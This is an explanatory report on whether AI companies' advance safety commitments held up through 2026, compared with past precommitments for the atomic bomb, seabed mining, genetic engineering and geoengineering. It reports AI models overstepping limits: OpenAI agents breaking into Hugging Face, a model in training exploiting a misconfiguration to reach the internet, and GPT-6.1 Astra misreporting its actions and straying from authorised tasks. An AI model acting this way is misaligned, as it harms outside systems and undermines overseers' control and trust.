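Anthropic first applied ASL-3 in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4. The main concern was that the model might help people with modest resources make chemical or biological weapons. The company did not know whether the model could do this. Its models were passing most of the biology tests it could run quickly, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests were too limited to show that the risk was high. Anthropic has also supported a long laboratory trial, but the results were ambiguous, partly because more powerful models were available by the time it ended.

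Anthropic decided to act as if the model had crossed the threshold. It used classifiers, programs that block dangerous material in users' requests and the model's answers, and it tightened security to make the model's weights harder to steal.

Anthropic's policy is the clearest case of a developer's early rule leading to later action. Anthropic had specified beforehand which ability would require which safeguards, and it acted while the evidence was still uncertain. It says the policy also spurred it to develop better classifiers. But only Anthropic can know what it would have done without the policy, and some competitors have built similar classifiers.

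Anthropic also loosened its rule eight days before the release. Version 2.2, which took effect on 14 May, no longer required the company's security to stop certain insiders from stealing the weights. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research criticised this as a late weakening of the standard. Under the one-year notice period for looser requirements described earlier, the old requirement would still have applied at the release.

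### Why Anthropic dropped the pause

On 24 February 2026, Anthropic replaced its Responsible Scaling Policy with version 3.0, which contains no promise to pause. Karnofsky, whose 2024 paper argued for if-then commitments, led the rewrite.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates what the company plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. For example, if AI can dramatically accelerate research, Anthropic recommends that every frontier developer make a strong argument that nobody, including its own staff and chief executive, could use its models to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic's own plan is less demanding. The company will pursue ambitious security projects, keep central records of its AI development, search them for suspicious behaviour, and report what it finds.

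Anthropic's main reason for the change is that one company's pause might make the world less safe. If it stopped while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and Anthropic would lose its ability to do safety research. Suppose five developers are equally likely to build the decisive system. One is careful and would have a 10 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe with it, while each of the others would have a 30 per cent chance. The overall risk is 26 per cent. If the careful developer stops and nothing else changes, the risk rises to 30 per cent. If its pause frightens the others into cutting their risk below 26 per cent, the world becomes safer.

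The argument therefore assumes that Anthropic is more careful than its rivals and that a pause would have little effect on them. The race model gives some reason to doubt the second assumption, because teams in the model take more precautions when they have fewer competitors. Williams and Freund add that a pause would have credibly signaled that the company took the risks seriously, which might have prompted others to act. Anthropic acknowledged in version 3.0 that the situation it feared had not yet arisen.

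The second reason is that a company has a motive to decide that a threshold has not been crossed if declaring it crossed would force the company to pause or pay for very expensive safeguards. In Anthropic's biology tests, the evidence supported either answer, which left room for that motive to influence the decision.

Anthropic also gave practical reasons. It said its thresholds were too ambiguous to persuade others of the danger, American politics had turned against regulation, and it could not meet some of the higher requirements alone. It cited a RAND report that found protecting model weights against the most capable attackers is "currently not possible" and would probably need help from national security agencies. Anthropic could have kept the promise by defining ASL-4 so loosely that it would be easy to meet, but it thought that would defeat the purpose.

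### Were promises broken?

Critics reply that Anthropic abandoned the promise just when keeping it might have started to require sacrifices. They argue that competition, unhelpful governments and uncertain tests were all foreseeable in 2023, and that a promise to pause is only useful if the company keeps it despite them. They add that Anthropic had already benefited, as people joined, funded or praised the company partly because of the promise.

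The defence is that the exception always existed. Williams and Freund accept that all the old commitments were conditional in principle, but note that Anthropic gave the impression that the pause was binding and did not correct people who believed it.

Both sides are partly right. Anthropic did not break the promise in the narrow sense, because none of its models is known to have reached a level for which it lacked the required safeguards. But the rewrite did much more than clear up a misunderstanding. Under version 2, Anthropic had to keep strong safeguards unless it could point to a rival without equivalent ones. Under version 3.0, it starts from weaker safeguards and adopts the stronger ones only if it has a clear lead or is confident that its rivals are doing the same. The stronger safeguards therefore no longer apply by default when nobody can see what rivals are doing.

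Williams and Freund compare three options. Anthropic could have kept the promise and paused, which would have meant falling behind. It could have kept the promise but used the exception, which would have given it a reason to argue that each new model added little risk. Or it could drop the promise openly and explain why, which they prefer. Their first reaction to version 3.0 was rather negative, but it became more favourable as they studied it. They had already thought Anthropic unlikely to pause, so they considered the loss of the promise smaller than other critics did.

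Two new duties helped win them over. Anthropic must publish a Risk Report every three to six months. The report must cover its public models and any unreleased ones that pose significant extra risk, and explain why Anthropic decided to proceed. Anthropic must also publish a roadmap of safety goals, which are explicitly not hard commitments, and grade its own progress towards them. It also promised to try to match any competitor's better safeguards if the cost was comparable.

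Williams and Freund still object that a report calling the risk unacceptable while defending a release will alarm people less than a pause would. They also argue that other companies, which modelled their frameworks on Anthropic's, may weaken them without publishing similar reports. Another objection is that Anthropic decides what to redact, and under version 3.0 it needed an outside reviewer only in narrow circumstances. Williams and Freund suggest that Anthropic could easily have made additional promises, such as requiring the board to approve the most capable models or fixing a minimum budget for safety work.

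Events over the next nine months gave some support to the incentive argument. They also showed that a threshold has little effect when crossing it triggers few requirements.

### The threshold Anthropic met in November 2026

Anthropic revised the policy again in 2026. Its August *Risk Report* (2026) lists new thresholds for automated AI research and for novel biological and chemical weapons, and changes to the procedures for redaction and review.

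*Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) sets out the new research threshold. Anthropic reaches it if a model could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. Anthropic also reaches it if the company observes or expects its AI capabilities to improve twice as fast as in the fastest extended period of progress it has seen without significant help from AI. This second test is met only if AI, rather than extra staff or chips, plausibly accounts for a substantial part of the speed-up, and the trend looks likely to bring still greater acceleration.

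Anthropic's previous policy had two research thresholds. A model would reach the lower one if it could do all the work of an entry-level remote researcher. Anthropic had promised that if a model reached this threshold, the company would make an "affirmative case" that it had reduced the risks to acceptable levels. Version 3.0 removed that threshold and the promise.

Anthropic was very close to the new threshold and may have met it. In its August report, Anthropic put the acceleration below a factor of two. According to Zinner, METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from the figures in a private version of the report. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. Most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned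 towards thinking the models had not.

METR also spent 11 weeks studying Anthropic's data and interviewing its staff, and published its results on 5 November, two weeks before Anthropic's shares began trading. Channel NewsAsia's *Anthropic's models improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI* reports METR's estimate that the models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, and that AI was responsible for perhaps 80 per cent of the acceleration. METR found no convincing evidence of a bottleneck that would slow progress over the following year, but cautioned that AI could not yet, by itself, make highly significant contributions to the most important stages of training.

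*AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by thezvi, gives METR's range of uncertainty as about 1.3 to 3. If that is a 95 per cent interval, and the uncertainty is symmetrical on a ratio scale, the chance that the true figure exceeds 2 is between 40 and 50 per cent. METR also used a different baseline from the one in Anthropic's policy. So even with access to Anthropic's private data, METR could not say with confidence whether the rule had come into force. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, read her colleagues' report and thought the threshold had already been crossed.

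Anthropic warned in its stock-market prospectus of 26 October that it might not notice a significant acceleration until afterwards. On 2 November, it added that this had happened before and that it might "imminently" meet the threshold. On 10 November, it announced in a further amendment that it had met the threshold. It based this determination on what it expected from future models and on its overall rate of progress. On 9 November, it had judged that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, though it called that assessment uncertain.

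Basing the decision on expectations helps a company avoid acting late, since benchmarks show faster progress only after the research behind it has finished. But outsiders can't check Anthropic's forecast, because the company did not disclose which future models it had in mind or how much acceleration it expected.

Under the policy, the declaration required Anthropic to pursue the security, monitoring and testing plans it had already announced and to have an outside expert review its reports, but not to stop anything. In November Anthropic was still "evaluating the implications". This fits the argument that companies admit to crossing a threshold more readily when the consequences are mild. Anthropic had spent years uncertain about its biology threshold, which carried more demanding requirements, but it declared this one met even though its newest model had not reached it.

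### Who could check Anthropic's claims

METR had far more access than any outsider had in 2023, when outsiders depended on what Anthropic chose to publish. But Anthropic could remove non-public information from METR's reviews. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (METR, 2026) discloses that the company redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

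Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they made METR's work harder to check, but said that revealing what was driving the speed-up could show rivals how to go faster. That concern is reasonable and will apply to nearly any evidence about the speed of AI research, but redacting the evidence means the public can learn METR's conclusions without being able to test them.

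An earlier review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), relied only on Anthropic's internal report, and Anthropic had the right to veto its publication. Anthropic made no redactions, and the reviewers did not change any conclusions during the process, but such a veto makes outside review a weak check on a company that wants to hide something.

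In September, Anthropic and OpenAI promised to give evaluators access similar to an employee's. thezvi thinks the companies are doing useful work with evaluators but have not given them the full access promised, in order to protect intellectual property.

### Claude Mythos Preview and the delayed training run

In April 2026, Anthropic decided not to release Claude Mythos Preview to the public because the model was unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Anthropic instead offered it to a limited group of companies and maintainers of important programs so they could repair their own systems first.

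No threshold in Anthropic's policy required it to restrict Mythos Preview. Earlier versions had kept cyber operations under assessment without making them a formal category, and Anthropic removed even that reference in version 3.0, less than two months before the restriction. The drafters had misjudged where the first serious trouble would come from. They wrote detailed rules for weapons and automated research, but Anthropic withheld the model because of its cyber capabilities.

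The decision was still good, but Anthropic made it alone and could have reversed it at any time. Different managers, or the same managers with a closer competitor, might have sold the model to everyone.

Anthropic's delay to its next model was also voluntary. On 30 November, Amodei announced that the company would postpone pretraining from November to January, by at least six weeks, to improve security and alignment. ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reports that he said no incident or specific concern had prompted the delay. Daily Sabah's *Anthropic delays next AI model by at least 6 weeks* reports that the company had already moved dozens of employees to security, safeguards and alignment and was moving more than 100 others. It was also building tightly restricted computing clusters to make its designs harder to steal.

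The timing suggests the delay was connected to the threshold Anthropic had declared met 20 days earlier, but the policy didn't require a delay and Amodei didn't say it did. He said Anthropic would extend the delay if it was not satisfied with its progress by January. The company will judge that progress itself and has published no condition for ending the delay.

Investors did not seem to mind. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9 per cent on the day of the announcement, less than two weeks after an offering that raised $81 billion. Many things affect a share price on any one day, so this is weak evidence that restraint costs little, but it does count against the idea that shareholders always punish it.

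Amodei also made a promise that resembles the one Anthropic had withdrawn. He wrote that he believes AI can be built safely and that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop". The promise has no test and no outside judge. thezvi objects that Amodei does not explain how Anthropic would discover that it was wrong.

### OpenAI's clause about its rivals

OpenAI adopted its Preparedness Framework in December 2023. The April 2025 version tracks models' abilities in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. A model at the "High" level could make existing kinds of severe harm easier to cause, and OpenAI must have sufficient safeguards before releasing it. A "Critical" model could create new ways of causing such harm, so the safeguards must also be in place during development. A group of OpenAI staff reviews the evidence and advises the company's leaders, who decide.

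In the same version, OpenAI added that it might adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It would first have to confirm that the risks had changed, publicly acknowledge the adjustment, judge that the adjustment did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

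The clause is a waiver written in advance, which is better than an exception invented under pressure. It starts from the strict requirement, as Anthropic's policy did before 2026, and it requires OpenAI to tell the public. Its weakness is that it measures each change against the existing risk. If five developers relax their rules in turn and each raises the overall risk by a tenth, the total rises by 61 per cent, though no single developer has added much. The company that wants the exception also decides whether its rival's safeguards are comparable, often without having seen them.

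### GPT-6 Astra reaches "Critical"

OpenAI first treated a model as High in cybersecurity in February 2026, as a precaution, like Anthropic's use of ASL-3. On 7 August, it announced that it could not rule out that the unreleased GPT-6 Astra had reached Critical. Reuters reported at the time that the company had paused internal work on Astra that did not meet its strengthened controls.

On 1 September, OpenAI declared Astra its first Critical model. Two days later, it began releasing it, first to selected organisations. The public version refuses advanced cyber requests, and Axios reported that OpenAI would limit the full cyber capabilities to a small group of testers.

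The framework clearly affected OpenAI's actions. OpenAI had described the threshold in 2025, and it later classified a very valuable model as having crossed it and restricted that model inside and outside the company. Its willingness to do so is some evidence against Anthropic's claim that thresholds with burdensome consequences discourage honest declarations, although the burden was moderate, since customers were using Astra within days.

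OpenAI had not settled beforehand what safeguards a Critical model needed. Its 2025 framework required staff to halt further development of such a model until the company had specified them. This left the most important condition to be written when the model already existed and customers were waiting for it. Anthropic had similarly left ASL-4 undefined. Both companies committed early to when they would act but put off deciding what safeguards would be enough, the decision on which a finished system is most likely to bias its makers.

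Outsiders could see that OpenAI had restricted the public model, but they had no agreed standard for judging the controls inside the company.

### Two pauses and a cancelled release

On 18 August, a month after its agents broke into Hugging Face, OpenAI announced that it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on models it planned to deploy. It also kept its largest planned run of this kind on hold until 28 August.

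The second pause was broader. In September, a research model briefly exploited a misconfiguration during training and gained limited internet access. OpenAI stopped other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. UA.News' *OpenAI resumes AI training without internet access* dates the incident to 2 September, but the Press Trust of India gave 20 September, which fits better with the pause becoming public around the 25th.

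OpenAI had said it would resume only when it was confident in its additional safeguards. It resumed on 1 October, after cutting off internet access for models in training. If the incident was on 20 September, the pause lasted at most 11 days. On 23 October, METR and Redwood Research announced that they had found several new vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal system. To its credit, OpenAI had organised the search itself, but the findings suggest that it restarted before it understood how its models might get out. OpenAI notified more than 100 organisations of unauthorised activity linked to its agents.

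OpenAI also cancelled the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI cancels October launch of GPT-6.1 Astra after failed safety tests*, reports that the model had failed safety and alignment tests, including tests of honesty. OpenAI said the model was not good enough at keeping to its authorised tasks or at telling users what it had done.

Weeks later, OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra (Bloomberg, *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release*, 2026). OpenAI announced the model in November, days before Anthropic's stock-market debut, and claimed that it beat Anthropic's best Fable model on a benchmark of professional work. Skipping a version cost OpenAI about a month and a half of sales from an improved product. The company had set no public pass mark for honesty or for staying within a task, so outsiders can't tell how much better GPT-6.2 was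 on the tests that GPT-6.1 failed.

No capability threshold triggered any of these three decisions. Two came after a model had escaped its test environment, and the third after a model had misbehaved in ordinary testing. OpenAI's leaders deserve credit for stopping when the framework did not clearly require it. But they chose when to start again, and nothing prevents them from choosing differently after the next incident. A rule based on these cases might require a halt whenever a model gains unauthorised access to an outside system, and let an outside evaluator decide when the halt ends.

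### The promises to the White House

Anthropic and OpenAI have unusually detailed frameworks, so their record may not be typical. In a 2025 study, *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang, Klyman and colleagues scored all 16 companies that had signed a set of eight voluntary commitments. Seven signed in July 2023, eight more that September, and Apple in 2024.

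The commitments included testing models before release, protecting unreleased weights, helping people recognise AI-generated content, and publishing what models can and cannot do. Wang and colleagues divided each commitment into specific criteria and scored each company on the percentage for which they found public evidence that it had complied. The average score was 53 per cent, and the highest was OpenAI's, at 83 per cent.

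The companies did worst on protecting model weights, with an average of 17 per cent. Eleven of the 16 scored zero, so the other five must have averaged about 54 per cent. The low average is worrying because stolen weights are hard to recover, but this score is also the hardest to interpret. A company that guards its weights well but doesn't discuss its security gets the same zero as one that leaves them exposed.

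That is the study's main weakness, and its authors conclude that companies that promise safe behaviour should also promise to disclose how they comply. The results also depend on how the researchers turned vague promises into criteria. The sample mixes frontier developers with firms such as Adobe and Palantir, for which some of the commitments matter less. The study has no comparison group of companies that signed nothing, so it cannot show whether signing changed anyone's behaviour. OpenAI received the top score, but its agents broke into Hugging Face a year later, which shows that a company can be open about safety and still fail at it.

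The White House commitments had no triggers, so companies were supposed to follow them from the start. Even so, the companies' average score was barely over half, based on what they were willing to disclose. An if-then commitment is harder to keep because the company has to act later, when acting may mean losing a lead.

### Rules, triggers and outcomes

In the table, "none" means that no published rule clearly required the action, so the company decided on it at the time.

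| Company | Rule | Trigger | Action | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Stricter safeguards for models that could help make weapons (2023) | Anthropic could not rule out that Claude Opus 4 had crossed the threshold | ASL-3 safeguards, May 2025 | Still in place |
| Anthropic | Pause if safeguards are not ready (2023) | Not known to have occurred | None | Anthropic dropped the promise in February 2026 |
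| Anthropic | More security, monitoring and reporting if AI doubles the pace of progress (2026) | Anthropic declared the threshold met, November 2026 | Work on existing plans; still assessing the implications | No halt required |
| Anthropic | None | Claude Mythos Preview's hacking ability | Limited release, April 2026 | Selected defenders had access first |
| Anthropic | None | Management wanted more time for safety work | Training of the next model delayed, November 2026 | January 2027 at the earliest |
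| OpenAI | Safeguards during development for "Critical" models (2025) | GPT-6 Astra's cyber abilities | Tighter internal controls and restricted access, August and September 2026 | Rollout began two days after the rating |
| OpenAI | None | Aftermath of the Hugging Face break-in | Two-week training pause, August 2026 | Largest run began on 28 August |
| OpenAI | None | A model in training reached the internet | Wider pause, September 2026 | Resumed on 1 October without internet access |
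| OpenAI | None | GPT-6.1 Astra failed safety tests | Release cancelled, September 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra released in November |
| 16 companies | Eight commitments to the White House (2023) | None needed | Varied by company | Average score of 53 per cent on public evidence |

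## What happened to rules set in advance for other technologies?

AI companies began writing rules for themselves only in 2023, and Anthropic and OpenAI have already loosened theirs. Governments and scientists have been setting rules in advance for other technologies for much longer. Four useful cases are a veto over the atomic bomb, a ban on mining the deep seabed without regulations, limits on genetic engineering, and principles for cooling the Earth by reflecting sunlight. For each, this section covers what people agreed and how long before anyone used the technology, whom the rule bound, when somebody first had a strong reason to break it, and what happened then.

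### The British veto over the atomic bomb

On 19 August 1943, President Roosevelt and Prime Minister Churchill agreed to pool their countries' atomic research. In the *Quebec Agreement* (1943), they promised never to use the bomb against each other, and not to use it against anyone else "without each other's consent". A committee of three Americans, two Britons and a Canadian would settle questions of interpretation. The agreement did not set an expiry date, a penalty for breaking it, or a procedure for deciding whether to consent.

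The Quebec Agreement bound the British and American governments, but very few people in either knew about it. According to the International Churchill Society (2013), the US Congress did not learn of it until 1947. In September 1944, Roosevelt and Churchill rejected the idea of telling the world about the bomb so that countries could agree on international control. *The Roosevelt-Churchill "Tube Alloys" Deal* (1944), their note of the conversation, also says the bomb "might perhaps, after mature consideration, be used against the Japanese".

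Britain considered its consent to the use of the atomic bomb only briefly. *Britain and Hiroshima* (Hymans, 2009) describes how Field Marshal Wilson, Britain's military representative in Washington, warned London on 30 April 1945 that the Americans would soon need an answer. Churchill and Sir John Anderson, who ran the British project, mainly discussed what form the consent should take. Churchill initialled the text on 1 July, and Wilson announced Britain's agreement at the Pentagon on 4 July, about a month before Hiroshima. According to the Office of the Historian's *Minutes of a Meeting of the Combined Policy Committee* (1945), the committee only took note of it. The consent covered all of Japan, with no limit on targets or the number of bombs.

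Historians disagree about why Britain consented so easily. The official British historians thought Britain was too weak to refuse. Others argue that Churchill wanted the bomb as a counterweight to the Soviet Union after the war, and supported its use so that Britain could stay in the project. Hymans objects that both explanations treat Britain as if it had one opinion. Churchill's three closest advisers on the bomb all had reservations, and one, the ambassador Lord Halifax, went to the US secretary of war, Henry Stimson, to suggest giving Japan 48 hours' warning. But Churchill refused to brief the cabinet or the military chiefs. When Anderson asked him to tell more people, he wrote in the margin, "What can they do about it?" Clement Attlee, who became prime minister less than two weeks before Hiroshima, said he had known "absolutely nothing" about the bomb.

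Both governments therefore obeyed the clause, but this is weak evidence that it could restrain anyone. Britain never refused consent, so nobody knows whether the United States would have accepted a refusal. A consent requirement for AI could have the same problem if one leader could consent without telling the people likely to object.

Britain's veto over American use of the bomb came under pressure once American legislators discovered it. Forrestal's *Memorandum of Conversation* describes a November 1947 meeting at which two senators raised the veto with Robert Lovett of the State Department. Lovett explained that Britain had wanted it partly for fear of reprisals if the United States used the bomb in a European war. One of the senators, Arthur Vandenberg, said he would have to propose conditions on long-term aid to Britain if the department did not achieve its aims, which included scrapping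 the veto and obtaining Britain's uranium.

The veto ended on 7 January 1948, through an informal arrangement that did not need the Senate's approval. Lovett told Congress that the "embarrassing political provisions" were gone (*Statement by the Under Secretary of State (Lovett)*, 1948). Britain also agreed to give up most of its idle uranium, although its negotiators had arrived with orders not to ship any. The clause had lasted less than four and a half years, and only while Britain had something the Americans needed enough to tolerate the veto.

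Attlee tried to recover part of the promise in December 1950, during the Korean War. Jessup's *Memorandum for the Record* (1950) reports that Truman told Attlee he would not consider using the bomb without consulting Britain. Truman declined to put this in writing, saying that writing down a man's word did not make it any better. American officials then persuaded the British to delete the promise from the minutes the two sides exchanged. The public statement said only that Truman wished to keep the prime minister informed.

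### Why the Franck Report had little effect

In June 1945, a committee of scientists on the American bomb project in Chicago, chaired by the physicist James Franck, proposed a condition that the Quebec Agreement lacked. The United States would first show the bomb to representatives of the United Nations in a desert or on a barren island. It could then use the bomb on Japan if the United Nations and the American public approved, perhaps after an ultimatum.

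Franck, Hughes and colleagues (1945) argued in *The Franck Report* that a surprise attack would destroy the trust needed for a treaty against nuclear weapons. They added that even if no treaty was possible, the United States would do better to keep the bomb secret, because delaying the arms race would give the country more time to build a stockpile. They expected other countries to need three or four years to overcome the American head start. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949, four years after Hiroshima.

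Their forecast was good, but it came too late to affect the decision. The committee advising Stimson had already recommended on 1 June that the United States use the bomb on Japan as soon as possible and without warning. The Chicago scientists organised in response after a briefing on the committee's findings, held on 2 June according to *The Manhattan Project*. Franck took their report to Washington on 12 June, but an aide falsely told him that Stimson was away, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *The Franck Report* (2017). Arthur Compton, a senior scientist on the project, attached a note complaining that the report left out the lives the bomb would probably save.

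The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History is unsure whether Stimson saw the Franck report. *Why the United States did not demonstrate the Bomb's power* (2016), in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, says Compton sent it to Stimson, who then asked a panel of four scientists, including Compton, for their view. Either way, the panel's answer did not help Franck's case. In *Recommendations on the Immediate Use of Nuclear Weapons*, Compton, Lawrence and colleagues (1945) wrote that they could "propose no technical demonstration likely to bring an end to the war". They also claimed no special competence in political and military questions. The museum adds that officials had set up the panel partly to calm discontented scientists.

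The report also asked leaders to give up a weapon that might end the war within weeks, in exchange for a better chance of a treaty that nobody had drafted. If the scientists had made their proposal in 1943, the leaders would have had less to give up and more time to prepare a demonstration. But Roosevelt and Churchill rejected international control in 1944, which suggests that they would probably have refused in 1943 too.

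### The seabed and the two-year deadline

The United Nations Convention on the Law of the Sea, adopted in 1982 and in force since 1994, treats the seabed beyond national waters as the common heritage of humankind. A company needs approval from the International Seabed Authority to mine there, and the Authority has to write the regulations. Countries agreed to this decades before anyone was ready to mine commercially. Companies mainly want to mine manganese nodules, which are lumps on the deep ocean floor that contain metals such as nickel and cobalt.

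The Authority has 172 members, but the United States never joined the treaty, partly because it objected to the mining provisions.

Some countries feared that others would block seabed mining indefinitely by never finishing the regulations, so a 1994 agreement added a deadline. If a member state whose company intended to apply for a mining contract asked for regulations, the International Seabed Authority's council had two years to adopt them. If the council missed the deadline, it still had to consider the application and could approve it provisionally. Lawyers dispute whether the council would have had to approve it.

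Nauru, a Pacific island state of about 12,000 people, invoked this clause in June 2021 on behalf of a subsidiary of The Metals Company, a Canadian firm. The deadline passed in July 2023 without a mining code, and the council also missed its later target of 2025.

The Metals Company never made the council decide on an application without a mining code, because it found a way around the treaty. In April 2025, Trump ordered American agencies to speed up seabed mining permits, and the company applied to the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) within days. Mondaq's *NOAA Finalizes Changes To Deep Seabed Mining Regulations* explains that Congress had passed the underlying law as a stopgap while countries were still negotiating the treaty, expecting the United States to join eventually.

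In January 2026, NOAA allowed companies to apply for an exploration licence and a mining permit together, instead of having to finish exploring first. The Metals Company then raised the area it wanted to mine from about 25,000 to 65,000 square kilometres (The Metals Company, *NOAA Determines TMC USA’s Consolidated Deep-Seabed Mining Application is in Substantial Compliance*, 2026). It estimates that the area holds 619 million tonnes of nodules. A second company passed an early stage of the American process in June (Schuler, *NOAA Advances Deep Sea Minerals Application in Latest U.S. Seabed Mining Move*, 2026).

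Conservation groups sued NOAA in September over its certification of one of The Metals Company's exploration applications. They say the agency withheld documents the public needed to comment on the plan (Center for Biological Diversity, *Lawsuit Challenges Trump Administration Greenlighting of International Deep-Sea Mining Exploration Permit*, 2026).

The American seabed mining permit was still pending in November, when The Metals Company expected a decision by mid-December (Marine Technology News, *The Metals Company Hopes for US Seabed Mining Permit Decision Next Month*, 2026). Mathlouthi (2026), in *The plume carries no flag*, writes that the United States "has begun to license" commercial recovery, which goes further than the November evidence supports.

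Mathlouthi also argues that a country outside the treaty still has duties under customary international law, which binds states whether or not they sign. The country must take care to prevent pollution and assess the effects of mining beforehand, because the sediment stirred up will drift beyond any licensed area. If that is right, leaving a treaty does not remove all the obligations in it. But someone still has to bring a case and get the government to comply.

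The American moves put pressure on the Authority. In March 2026 its head, Leticia Carvalho, said she wanted the code finished by the end of the year, having previously expected it to take several years. Grist's *Indigenous rights, the environment, and international law* attributes the change partly to Trump's policy, and quotes a campaigner who warned against "a futile race" because a code would not bring the companies back. Carvalho counted more than 30 open disagreements, which included liability and how to share the benefits, according to A&O Shearman's *Deep Sea Mining In 2026* (2026). The July session ended without a code, and by then more than 45 countries supported a moratorium, as blue News' *Deep-sea mining* (2026) reports.

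The Authority is also investigating two subsidiaries of The Metals Company, which hold exploration contracts under its system while their parent applies to the United States. The subsidiaries have sued the Authority. EJIL: Talk!'s *Institutional Discretion, Due Process and the Common Heritage of Humankind* (2026) describes this as the first contentious case before the tribunal's seabed chamber.

Nobody is known to have mined the international seabed commercially, so the rule has not yet failed. But the rule isn't the only reason, since the technology was immature and mining was unprofitable for most of that time. Seabed mining also gives much more warning than AI does, because a company needs ships, years of surveys and a public permit, whereas an AI developer can start using a model internally the day it is finished.

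### Asilomar and the limits on genetic engineering

Biologists first joined DNA from different organisms in the early 1970s. In July 1974, Paul Berg and ten colleagues published a letter in *Science* asking researchers everywhere to postpone experiments that gave bacteria new genes for antibiotic resistance or toxins, or that joined DNA from cancer-causing or other animal viruses to DNA that could copy itself in bacteria. The bacterium most laboratories used is a relative of one that lives in the human gut, so an escape might have spread disease. The request was voluntary, and no laboratory is known to have ignored it.

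In February 1975, about 150 people, most of them biologists, met at Asilomar in California and replaced the moratorium with a graded system. The more dangerous an experiment seemed, the more secure the laboratory had to be and the more researchers had to rely on weakened bacteria that could not survive outside it. Some experiments still had to wait. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) turned these recommendations into guidelines in June 1976, six years before the first genetically engineered medicine, human insulin, went on sale.

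The NIH guidelines on recombinant DNA bound researchers who received NIH money, and the agency could enforce them by withdrawing it. In 1977 a team in San Francisco used a piece of bacterial DNA that NIH had not yet certified, and later destroyed the resulting material. In 1980 Martin Cline of the University of California, Los Angeles treated two patients abroad with engineered DNA without the necessary approval, and NIH took away some of his funding. The guidelines did not bind companies, though most said they would follow them. From 1978, NIH relaxed its requirements as experiments suggested that the danger was smaller than people had feared.

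This is the most successful of the four cases, but also an easy one. A laboratory that waited lost some months, and its rivals were waiting too. Berg's group could also study the danger directly, by checking whether weakened bacteria survived. AI developers can't yet test as cleanly whether a model will misbehave, and they stand to lose much more by waiting.

Critics complained that the scientists had written rules for their own work and had left biological weapons and ethics off the agenda. The Soviet Union was secretly expanding its biological weapons programme at the time, and US guidelines could not have stopped it. Non-scientists did get a say in Cambridge, Massachusetts, where the city council halted some experiments in 1976 while a panel of residents studied them. After hearing evidence for several months, the panel recommended letting the work proceed with extra safeguards.

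Gene drives pose a harder problem. Normally an animal passes a given copy of a gene to about half its offspring, but a gene drive copies itself so that nearly all of them inherit it. If the drive works perfectly and does its carriers no harm, and if a share q of the gene copies in a population carry it, the share after n generations is

1 − (1 − q)^(2ⁿ).

The gene drive spreads from 1 per cent to 27 per cent after five generations and 92 per cent after eight. An ordinary gene with no advantage would stay at about 1 per cent. Researchers hope to use drives against the mosquitoes that carry malaria, but one careless field trial could alter a species across several countries.

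In *Core Commitments for Field Trials of Gene Drive Organisms*, published in *Science* in December 2020, five years after the first gene drive in malaria mosquitoes, Kanya Long and more than 40 other researchers and specialists promised to work with local communities as fair partners, test whether a drive is effective and safe, seek independent assessment by regulators, and prepare to monitor and limit its effects. The promises bind only the people who made them, and they remain untested because no field trial of a gene drive is publicly known. A government, however, has already stopped a gene drive project. In August 2025, Burkina Faso ended the work of Target Malaria, which develops gene drives, after the group had released engineered mosquitoes that did not carry one.

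### Solar geoengineering and the Oxford Principles

Solar geoengineering means cooling the Earth by reflecting a little more sunlight into space, for example by spraying sulphur dioxide into the upper atmosphere. In 2009, Steve Rayner of the University of Oxford and four colleagues proposed five principles for geoengineering in general: governments should regulate it as a public good, the public should take part in decisions, researchers should publish their plans and results, independent bodies should assess the effects, and governance should be in place before deployment. A committee of the British parliament endorsed the principles in 2010. The principles were not binding and did not specify what kind of governance would be enough.

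University researchers have since abandoned several outdoor experiments. In 2012, a British project cancelled a plan to spray water from a tethered balloon, partly because of the lack of rules and partly because of a related patent application. Harvard researchers postponed a balloon flight in Sweden in 2021 after objections from the Saami Council, which represents Indigenous people in the region, and dropped the project in 2024. Also in 2024, the city of Alameda in California stopped a University of Washington team from spraying sea-salt particles from the deck of an old aircraft carrier.

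In 2022 the founder of Make Sunsets, a start-up, released balloons in Mexico carrying a few grams of sulphur dioxide, without asking the government. The company then began selling "cooling credits". Mexico announced in January 2023 that it would ban such experiments, but the company continued in the United States. Another start-up, Stardust, raised $60 million in 2025 to develop its own reflective particle. It says it would deploy the technology only at governments' request, but a privately owned particle fits poorly with the idea of geoengineering as a public good.

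The voluntary principle mostly stopped people who cared what others thought of them, a small-scale example of the unilateralist's curse. The damage was negligible, because cooling the planet noticeably would take millions of tonnes of sulphur dioxide a year. A programme that large would be visible from space and would have to continue for decades. An AI system can do harm at a much smaller scale, without anyone outside the company noticing.

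### How the cases compare

The table adds AI developers' own use of their best models for comparison.

| Case | Who could break the rule | Would outsiders notice? | Gain from breaking it | Result by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atomic bomb | Two governments | Yes, but only after the explosion | A possible end to the war | Obeyed in 1945, cancelled in 1948 |
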